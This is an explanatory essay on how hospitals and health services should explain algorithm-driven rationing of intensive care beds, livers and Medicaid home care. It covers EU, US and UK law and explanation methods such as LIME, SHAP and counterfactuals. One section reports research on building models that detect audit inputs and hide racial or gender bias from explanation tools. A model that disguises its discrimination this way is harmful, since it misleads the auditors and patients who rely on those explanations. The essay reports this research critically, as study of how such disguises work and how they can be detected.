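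Hospitals should probably explain their policies in the same way, but this would not replace reasons for individual cases. A public defence of the intensive care policy would not reveal that the laboratory had mixed up Ruth's results.

Policy changes need reasons too. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first, finds that it is treating far more White patients than Black patients, and switches to treating the poorest first. The hospital might be able to defend either policy, but it also has to explain why it switched. If NHSBT starts allocating livers by need instead of benefit, it will owe liver patients a similar explanation.

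### What each audience needs

Ordish and colleagues point out that a request for an explanation often contains an unspoken comparison. When Ruth's daughter asks why her mother didn't get the bed, she may mean why it went to Idris, why the doctors expected so little from treatment, or why a large hospital had only one bed free. The hospital has to find out which she means before it can give a useful answer.

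Other people will ask about the same decision for different purposes:

| Who is asking | What they need to find out | Level that serves them |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or family | Whether the facts were right and the ground was fair | Case, with the policy in outline |
| Clinician | Whether to trust the estimate for this patient | Model and case |
| Appeal panel | Whether staff followed the policy and treated similar patients alike | Case and policy, and the model if something looks wrong |
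| Regulator | Whether the model is safe and works for the patients it will be used on | Model |

Patients may not want to check the model themselves. In the interview study *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, patients at increased risk thought doctors, not patients, should assess whether an AI system was reliable. They also wanted the doctor's help in working out whether an implanted defibrillator would suit their lives. These patients were thinking about their own treatment, though. Ruth's daughter may be less willing to rely on the doctors who gave the bed to someone else, so it would help if she could talk to someone who had no part in the decision.

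Clinicians need to know more about the model. According to *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, doctors have to understand how a patient's condition bears on the possible treatments, trust the evidence and the reasoning behind it, understand the benefits and harms, and explain them clearly. Lim and colleagues describe a doctor who disagrees with a model and sees that its recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

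Researchers can also learn from transparent models. Lim and colleagues cite work on cardiac arrest patients treated with a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs. A model's predictions turned out to depend on creatinine, which researchers then included in a new score for choosing whom to treat this way. Such details are less useful in an emergency, when stopping to study them may do the patient more harm than good. For intensive care, it may therefore be better to teach doctors beforehand which patients the model tends to misjudge.

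An appeal panel can usually work like Babic and colleagues' appeals court, by checking the stated reasons against the facts and the policy. But unlike a court, the panel may have only a score to review, with no record of how the original decision was made. Unless staff write down their reasons when they make the decision, the panel will be judging a defence the hospital wrote for the appeal. The panel should also be able to have the model rerun with corrected facts, and to call in an expert if the hospital has given similar patients conflicting reasons.

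Regulators need evidence that a model is safe and effective. Ordish and colleagues suggest that developers can provide this more easily if the model is interpretable or if they can turn it into a set of rules, because a regulator can then compare the inputs it relies on with the scientific literature. A regulator who saw the nursing home among the inputs could have asked for evidence before any hospital used the model. But approving the model would not settle whether the policy is fair.

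## What reasons does the law require?

Whether Ruth's family could force the hospital to give reasons depends on where she lives. European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation when software makes an important decision about them by itself. American courts have ordered states to explain cuts to care that people already receive. English judges ask whether a rationing policy is rational, but they have never required public bodies to give reasons for every decision.

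### Automated decisions in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person affected has explicitly consented. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. Articles 13 to 15 also require it to tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

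In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means. A phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. When she asked the credit agency to explain, it sent her a score that showed very good credit and told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. An expert for the Austrian court thought she needed the formula, her value on each factor, and a year of scores calculated in the same way so that she could check her own.

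The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy that right, because she could not easily understand either. But the agency could not refuse to explain just because the calculation was complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

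The words "actually applied" matter for the dispute about whether reasons must describe how an algorithm works. A good argument for the hospital's decision would not meet this duty if it was unrelated to how the software reached that decision. But the hospital might meet the duty by telling Ruth how much higher her estimate would have been if she had lived at home, even though this wouldn't show that her address should have counted.

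The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. Instead, the company has to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, which matters for allocation because a full explanation of why Ruth didn't get the bed would compare her with Idris, and his medical records are private.

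Article 22 may apply even if a doctor makes the final decision. In 2023, the Court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, this is so if someone else "draws strongly" on the score. Ruth would have a good case if the doctors nearly always followed the model. However, the GDPR protects only living people, so if she died, her daughter would have to rely on whatever rights national law gives to relatives. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so hospitals need to check the current text as well as the ruling.

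### The AI Act and its delayed start

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The deployer, here the hospital rather than the company that built the system, must provide the explanation. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 clearly applies when a doctor uses the system's output to decide, so Ruth would not have to show that the doctors had left the decision to the software.

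The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include systems for emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services such as healthcare. A tool that sorts patients in an emergency department is therefore covered, but tools that allocate intensive care beds or organs are harder to classify. Ruth and Idris both qualified for the bed, so the hospital was arguably deciding priority rather than eligibility, although a judge might count the decision as emergency triage. Many medical prediction tools are high-risk only because they are medical devices, and Article 86 does not cover them.

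A points table that a committee wrote by hand is probably not an AI system under the Act, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A patient could find such a table as hard to understand as an AI system, but Article 86 would not give her a right to an explanation.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But a few days earlier, the EU brought in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it seems to have little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. If a public hospital refuses a patient a bed today, the patient would probably have to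 rely on the GDPR.

### Unexplained cuts in Idaho

The main American cases concern Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2011, Idaho cut the home-care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, in some cases by 42%, according to a complaint that Courthouse News Service quoted. The state did not explain the cuts in its letters.

The calculation was simple. An assessor visited each person and filled in a six-page form about needs such as help with eating and using the toilet. Software then started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further changes. Anyone with the table could have redone the sum, but Idaho at first refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret,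 according to ACLU of Idaho's *ACLU Seeks Statewide Due Process Protections*. (The ACLU is a civil liberties organisation.)

Under the US Constitution, a state may not take away someone's property without due process, and courts treat a person's existing benefits as property. To decide how much process is due, judges weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how far extra safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the letters Idaho sent to people whose Medicaid budgets had fallen were inadequate because they did not explain why. The Medicaid Act also requires notices to include reasons (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

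The following year, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho examined the budget tool itself. Idaho had started with 3,512 records but built the tool from only 733, mostly because the others had errors or missing data. Officials expected the tool to set budgets too low for 10–15% of participants but had never checked how many it did. Staff used to reconsider budgets by hand, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered.

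Appeals did little to correct this. People had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", which Idaho had not defined, and officials turned down first-stage appeals without giving reasons. Assessors worked out some of the scores in a 20-page booklet, where an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Hearing officers would not make the state produce the booklet, because its publisher wanted to protect its copyright. Winmill found that the tool and the appeals process both violated due process, and ordered Idaho to produce plans within 90 days to:

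- let people see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in appeals
- make sure that each person had someone competent to help with an appeal
- define "health and safety" and the evidence people needed
- improve the tool and test it regularly

Better letters alone would not have been enough, because many participants couldn't read them and almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator. Winmill also told Idaho to describe in its letters what the assessor had relied on, so that people could dispute it. But he refused to rule that cutting services for budgetary reasons was unlawful. Idaho could still ration care, as long as people could find out why it had cut theirs and challenge mistakes.

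According to the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho agreed in 2016 to develop a new system but has yet to introduce a fair one, and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process. Idaho also considered a replacement tool whose publisher would not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. Another judge ruled that keeping the manual from them "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reported.

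### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of home care each person needed. In January 2016, it switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, had her care cut from 46 hours a week to 35. She was one of the 47% of participants who lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), an account by the lawyers who represented her.

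After a three-day trial, Judge D. Price Marshall ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the cut in writing. The explanation had to use plain terms, refer to the relevant parts of the method, and be "as specific as reasonably practicable" about her health and the care she was losing. During the trial, the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, found that the state's software had put Jacobs in a less severe group than it should have. A letter that only defended the new method would not have revealed this error.

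In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled only partly for Jacobs. It ruled for the state on her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, whereas Winmill had required Idaho to write standards for its appeals.

Other Arkansans challenged how the state had adopted the algorithm. In May 2018, a state court barred its use for everyone until the state adopted it properly, because the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. The Arkansas Department of Human Services describes the ruling in *Court Ordered Information*. The state could not go back to relying on nurses, because the federal Medicaid agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*.

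A right to appeal also depends on whether care continues during the appeal. After the state introduced another tool in 2019, three people lost all their home care for two to three months even though they had appealed and asked to keep it. The state admitted this was a mistake. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit let them sue, and they later settled for $120,000 each.

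These rulings have limits. In 2025, the same appeals court threw out a suit by Gillian Filyaw, who said that Nebraska's letter ending her Medicaid coverage was inadequate. The judges held that the state was immune because she had not alleged an ongoing violation (ElderLawAnswers, *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*). In *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026), she petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision.

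The cases probably would not help Ruth even if she lived in the US. She never had the bed, so she would struggle to argue that anyone had taken it from her. Patients waiting for a liver have the same problem. The constitutional duty also binds only governments, so it would not apply to private hospitals. But the Arkansas order is a useful model for a letter to a patient, since it requires the facts, the method and the connection between them.

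### What American hospitals can find out about predictive tools

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required makers of certified patient record software to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as a sepsis alert. These include who built and paid for the tool, its purpose, the data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performs. Makers must also manage the tool's risks. Certified software supports care in more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

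On 26 October 2026, the health department finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements from 28 December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that officials gave three arguments: clinicians rarely opened these labels, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. The department expects HTI-5 as a whole, which also drops many unrelated requirements, to save $1.55 billion.

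A large majority of public commenters opposed removing the labels. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers are the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, so it doesn't matter much that doctors ignore the labels on a night shift. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital may struggle to make a large supplier agree.

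The critics have the better argument about allocation. A purchasing committee that read on a label that a tool predicted the cost of care could have asked whether cost was a good proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues had to discover from patient records that it was not. Patients lose less, because developers never had to show them the labels.

### Reasons for rationing in the UK

Public bodies in England and Wales have no general duty to give reasons, but judges sometimes impose one because fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving life sentences why they had to spend a certain number of years in prison. In the same year, the High Court refused to make a funding council explain its low rating of a dental institute's research, because it saw the rating as a matter of academic judgement. A patient refused a liver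 has at least as much at stake as the prisoners, and NHSBT would find it hard to argue that it cannot express its priorities, because it has already written them into a formula.

When patients challenge rationing, judges mostly leave the priorities to the NHS. In the Child B case, the Court of Appeal said that courts could not decide how best to spend a limited budget. But a rationing policy must be rational. In *Rogers* (2006), an NHS trust had refused to pay for the breast cancer drug Herceptin except in exceptional cases, while insisting that cost was not the reason. The Court of Appeal found this policy irrational because the trust had no sensible way to distinguish one eligible patient from another. Regulations from 2012 also require NHS bodies in England to give written reasons when they refuse an individual's request to fund a treatment. That duty concerns funding for treatments, so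 it does not clearly help someone waiting for a bed or an organ.

In *Eisai* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the NHS, should have given a drug company a working copy of the spreadsheet model behind its advice on dementia drugs. NICE had provided a read-only copy, so the company couldn't change the assumptions and see how the results changed. The ruling was about consulting a company, but liver patients could make a similar argument for a calculator.

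Public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages, and disabled people. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about the software as an excuse. A health service that buys an allocation model whose details are secret could face the same problem.

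The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The new rules allow more automated decisions, though they keep tighter limits on those that use health data. People have the right to receive information about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person step in. These rights apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. NHSBT could argue that they don't apply to liver allocation because a surgeon accepts or declines each liver. That argument is less convincing for a patient whose score is so low that no surgeon ever considers her for one. British judges may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

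### Three kinds of duty

The table sorts the main duties by what people have to disclose.

| What they must disclose | Who owes it to whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That an algorithm was used | Organisations that automate significant decisions, to the people affected (GDPR) | In force |
| That an algorithm was used | Deployers of Annex III systems, to the people affected (AI Act, Article 26) | From December 2027 |
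| Information about the tool | Makers of certified record software, to US hospitals | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Reasons for the decision | Organisations that automate significant decisions, to people who ask (GDPR) | In force |
| Reasons for the decision | Deployers of Annex III systems, to people who ask (AI Act, Article 86) | Little effect before December 2027 |
| Reasons for the decision | US states, to Medicaid recipients whose care they cut | In force, but sometimes hard to enforce |
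| Reasons for the decision | NHS bodies in England, to patients whose funding requests they refuse | In force |

A patient who learns only that the hospital used an algorithm knows what to ask about but cannot yet dispute anything.

None of these duties clearly requires a health service to defend the goal it chose. NHSBT could tell a 25-year-old exactly how it calculated her score without justifying its decision to stop counting after five years. To challenge that decision in court, she would probably have to argue that it was irrational, as in *Rogers*, or that NHSBT had not properly considered its effect on younger people.

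## Why are learned prediction models hard to explain?

Anyone with the table could redo the sum that set Idaho's care budgets. A computer can redo a neural network's calculation just as exactly, and a hospital could publish every step, but someone who read them all might still not know why the model gave Ruth 8 points rather than 18.

### From a points score to a neural network

A hypothetical score for intensive care priority depends on only two facts: whether the patient's need is urgent and whether she is frail. A points score might start everyone at 0.2, add 0.3 for urgency and subtract 0.1 for frailty. Each fact changes the score by the same amount for every patient, so a frail patient with an urgent need can see how she got 0.4.

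A regression can work the same way, but statisticians often add interactions, which make the effect of one fact depend on another. If frail patients gain less from urgent treatment, the formula might take off a further 0.1 for anyone who is both urgent and frail, which brings her down to 0.3. Frailty then takes off 0.1 if the patient isn't urgent and 0.2 if she is. Two facts have only one possible interaction, but the UK liver score has 22 inputs, which make 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three. NHSBT uses only a few of these, but even so, its ratio for bilirubin is easy to misread.

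A decision tree makes interactions easier to see. It could ask whether the patient is urgent and then whether she is frail, and sort everyone into four groups:

| | Not frail | Frail |
|---|---|---|
| Not urgent | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Urgent | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each further question can double the number of groups, so a tree with ten questions per patient can have 1,024 groups. A patient can still follow her own ten answers, but it is harder to say how age affects the predictions in general, because age may come up in several questions with a different cut-off each time.

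If an ensemble has 500 trees and a patient's data goes through six checks in each, the patient's score depends on 3,000 checks. Each check is still easy to follow, but nobody can keep them all in mind. A slightly different blood result may raise the output of some trees and lower that of others. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* describes ensembles that predict deaths among intensive care patients with an irregular heartbeat. The researchers used SHAP to explain the predictions, but they warn that some clinicians may still see the models as black boxes. They did not test whether clinicians understood the explanations.

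A neural network is harder still to follow because the values it calculates along the way have no names. Suppose a small network takes 20 facts about a patient and has two layers of 50 units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies all 20 facts by its own weights and adds up the results. The total mixes creatinine, age and 18 other facts, so it doesn't correspond to anything a doctor would recognise, and the next layer mixes 50 of these totals. Even this small network has about 3,650 adjustable settings. *Developing and Validating Multi-Modal Models for Mortality Prediction in COVID-19 Patients* notes that a weight in a deep network has no clinical meaning by itself, though a weight in a linear model can have one. Networks that read X-rays take in pixels, so even their inputs aren't named facts.

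Experts may be unable to explain why a model gives a certain output for a certain input, or how the training data led to the model's settings. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) takes this distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Ruth's daughter needs to know about both. Even if the hospital can show that the nursing home lowered her mother's estimate, it may not know what in the past records led the model to count the nursing home that way.

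### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME fits a simple formula around one patient. The software makes many altered copies of her record, runs the black box on each, and looks for a short weighted sum that gives similar results. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like her. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe this as choosing the simple formula *g* that makes the following total as small as possible:

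Σ π(*x′*) × [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box, *x′* is an altered copy of the patient's record, and π(*x′*) is larger for copies closer to the original. Ω(*g*) penalizes longer formulas. The resulting formula describes how the model behaves for records similar to this patient's, and may be wrong about others. It also depends on how the software alters the records and how it measures closeness.

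A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. The hospital gave Ruth's daughter one when it told her that the estimate would have been 18 points if Ruth had lived at home. Staff can check such a statement by running the model again, which makes it more faithful than an approximation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, in which counterfactuals scored higher than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

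But a true counterfactual can still mislead, because one prediction usually has many. Suppose Ruth's estimate would also have risen to 16 points, just above Idris's 15, if her kidneys had been healthy. A hospital could mention only the kidneys, and her daughter would never learn about the nursing home. Counterfactuals also describe changes to the record, which may not correspond to changes in the patient's health. For example, moving Ruth home would raise her estimate without making her stronger.

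### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. It treats the facts about a patient as the members and the model's output as what they produce together. To find the credit for one fact, it works out how much the output changes when that fact joins each possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average. Popoola and Sheppard give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

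φ(*j*) = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

φ(*j*) is the credit for fact *j*, and *n* is the number of facts. *S* is a set of facts that doesn't include *j*, |*S*| is the number of facts in it, and the sum covers every such set. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it knows only the facts in *S*. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The fraction gives each possible order in which the facts could join the same weight.

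Consider Nora, a patient who is both urgent and frail, and the four scores in the table above. The baseline is 0.2, the score for someone who is neither. Urgency alone gives 0.5, frailty alone gives 0.1, and both together give 0.3. With two facts, there are only two orders in which they can join:

| Order | Change from urgency | Change from frailty |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, then frailty | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
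| Frailty, then urgency | 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| Average (the credit) | +0.25 | −0.15 |

Shapley credits always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, which for Nora is +0.1. Two facts that make the same difference in every combination get equal credit, and a fact that never changes the output gets none. With 22 facts there are more than four million combinations, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample of them.

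If Nora were not frail, her score would have been 0.5, a gain of 0.2. She might reasonably infer a gain of 0.15 from the credit for frailty, but that credit is an average that includes a case that doesn't apply to her, in which a frail patient isn't urgent.

The credits also depend on whom the hospital compares Nora with. If the comparison patient is urgent but not frail, the baseline is 0.5, urgency gets no credit and frailty gets −0.2. Nora and the model are the same as before, but if the hospital based its letter on this comparison, it would not give urgency as a reason for her score. SHAP usually compares a patient with many others and averages the results, so the hospital has to decide which patients to include.

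Nora also can't learn from the credits whether frailty should count, whether staff assessed hers correctly, or who got the bed instead. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of heart damage from cancer drugs, adds that a fact with a high SHAP value influences the model but does not necessarily cause the illness.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods for explaining predictions at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They counted methods as disagreeing if they picked out different facts as most important, put them in a different order, or differed on whether a fact raised or lowered the output.

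The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four sets of data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One model used seven facts to predict whether the COMPAS tool would rate a defendant as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, facts that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other for several defendants. The methods agreed even less about a model that sorted news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Disagreement about neural networks was similar to or greater than disagreement about a simple regression. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about photographs that the researchers had divided into patches.

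Twenty-five researchers and data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of their responses about settling such conflicts, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A hospital that uses one of these explanation methods to draft letters to patients might therefore give the same patient different reasons for the same model's output if it had bought different software.

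Clinicians may not mind if two explanations of the same prediction conflict. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses an alert that a patient was about to deteriorate, with two different explanations. The disagreement didn't worry them much as long as the alert was accurate. This makes sense for an alert, because staff can examine the patient. But the researchers used only correct alerts, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians could have used the conflict to spot a false one. One nurse thought that a tool for assigning beds needed less explanation than a tool for diagnosing pneumonia. That may be true when every patient will get a bed, but when beds are short, the family of a patient who doesn't get one would probably disagree.

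### Explanations that hide bias

Someone can hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP because these methods test the model on artificial records, which often look unlike those of real people. Slack and colleagues built models that decided only by race or, for loans, only by gender, then added a component that detected artificial records and applied a harmless rule to them.

In the simplest tests, LIME ranked the harmless fact first for every case in two sets of data and for 91% of cases in a third. SHAP was harder to fool, but the sensitive fact still dropped from first place in 84% to 100% of cases. That share fell to about 70% when the harmless rule used two facts instead of one. The disguised models still discriminated against real people. Those designed to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original biased models every time, and those designed to fool SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of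 cases.

A hospital has little reason to do this to itself, but a supplier with a product to sell might have one. By comparing the decisions about real patients from different groups, auditors could still detect a bias that the explanation hides.

Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that its reasoning is fair, even without deliberate deception. They also cite evidence that explanations tend to be less accurate for minority groups, whose members may have the most reason to ask for them.

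### What Shapley credits cannot guarantee

A patient or doctor often wants to know whether changing a fact would raise or lower the score. Shapley credits can be completely wrong about this. Suppose another model gives these scores:

| | Not frail | Frail |
|---|---|---|
| Not urgent | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Urgent | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Nora again gets 0.3, with a credit of +0.25 for urgency and −0.15 for frailty. But under this model, she would score 0.5 if her case were not urgent, so urgency lowers her score even though its credit is positive. She can't tell from the credits which of the two models the hospital uses.

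*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Its theorem covers every method that shares two properties with SHAP. First, the credits must add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and the baseline. Second, if a model adds up a separate effect for each fact, each credit must depend only on that fact's own effect. The theorem also requires that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as a neural network can.

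Suppose a doctor uses the credits to decide whether raising a patient's creatinine would raise or lower her score. Let *p* be the chance of a correct answer that the doctor can guarantee for models in which it raises the score, and *q* the chance for models in which it lowers it. The theorem states that:

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Anyone can reach this limit by tossing a coin, which gives *p* = *q* = 0.5. The proof uses the fact that the credits depend partly on the model's outputs for the comparison patients, who may be nothing like this one. A model can behave in any way near this patient and still produce any credit, because its outputs for distant patients can make up the difference. The same credit for creatinine can therefore come from a model in which creatinine raises this patient's score or from one in which it lowers it.

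This result covers the worst case, and explanations of real models might be more reliable. The researchers also studied randomly chosen models from a very simple family with one input, and found that the credit had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether SHAP and a similar method could reveal which way a small change would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a given fact at all. Both methods did little better than guessing. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

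As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Staff could test the effect of Ruth's address this way instead of reading it off a chart of credits. To learn whether address also matters for other patients, they should repeat the test on other records.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Explanations can also differ because they come from different models. Creatinine and urea both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so they usually rise together. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same records, and one relies on creatinine while the other relies on urea. The models may be equally accurate, but a patient would hear that her creatinine counted against her under one and that her urea did under the other.

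*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of facts can avoid this problem when facts overlap in this way. The ranking can't have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it matches how the model in use relies on each fact.
- It is stable, so equally good models get the same ranking.
- It is complete, so for any two facts it puts one above the other.

In the example, a faithful ranking has to put creatinine first for one model and urea first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave creatinine and urea tied. The researchers checked their proof with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

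A hospital could give a less complete explanation and tell the patient that poor kidney function lowered her score, without choosing between the two tests. This would often be more useful to her. But grouping overlapping facts can hide a problem if one of them should not affect the score. For example, a nursing home address overlaps with frailty, and Ruth's daughter needs to know which of them the model used.

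The difference between the models matters most for unusual patients. If a patient has high creatinine but normal urea, perhaps because of a laboratory error, one model may put her near the bottom of the list and the other near the top. Lazar wants institutions to disclose this kind of fragility, and the hospital could check for it before refusing her a bed.

### Are approximate explanations worth having?

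In a 2021 article in Science with two colleagues, Babic and Cohen, who later co-wrote *Justifiability and AI*, warned against relying on post hoc explanations. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* sets out their reasons. An explanation that only approximates a black box gives people "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the black box works. Changing a few pixels can produce a different explanation for nearly the same image. And if a system combines several black boxes, an investigator has to piece together a partial explanation of each to find out what went wrong.

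The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that an explanation is sometimes wrong about what the model does unless it matches the model perfectly, in which case the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model.

Hatherley and colleagues defended post hoc explanations in the Hastings Center Report, pointing out that scientists learn a lot from models that are literally false, such as idealisations and simulations. In one experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs did, which suggests that they had learned something real about the model. In another, radiologists reading chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI also highlighted the areas that had influenced it. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues think hospitals should combine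 these explanations with information about who designed the system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail, and they don't expect any one method to solve the whole problem.

Some recent uses support SHAP explanations. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, heart surgery researchers now routinely report SHAP values, which can help teams discuss individual patients and notice when a model behaves implausibly. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital system in which 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their shifts. Nurses who used the explanations more were more satisfied, but they may have looked more often because they were satisfied. Nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly.

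The defence is convincing for diagnosis, where a radiologist can compare the highlighted area with the rest of the X-ray. It is weaker against Babic and colleagues' allocation example, in which there are more kidney patients than dialysis machines. They think the hospital should use an interpretable model from the start, even if it is less accurate, for the sake of a fair procedure. A patient refused dialysis has nothing to check an approximate explanation against, so she can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

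Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who turns down a proposal, saying there is no money for it, when he is really worried about his own role. Lack of money is a good reason, but finding the money wouldn't change his mind. Similarly, a patient told that her frailty kept her off the list might spend months building up her strength, only to find that the model had responded to her postcode.

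*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The reviewers argue that a black-box model can be acceptable in allocation if a person makes the decision, because patients can still understand and appeal that person's reasoning. But a doctor who has only the model's estimate, as in Ruth's case, can offer little reasoning of her own.

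### Do explanations help clinicians notice mistakes?

Regulators and hospitals often hope that clinicians will use explanations to catch a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. Their online survey included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant saw nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure participants' baseline accuracy, and six came with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations alongside the predictions.

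Some of the models were deliberately biased. One predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Participants were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows the change in their accuracy with AI, in percentage points.

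| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

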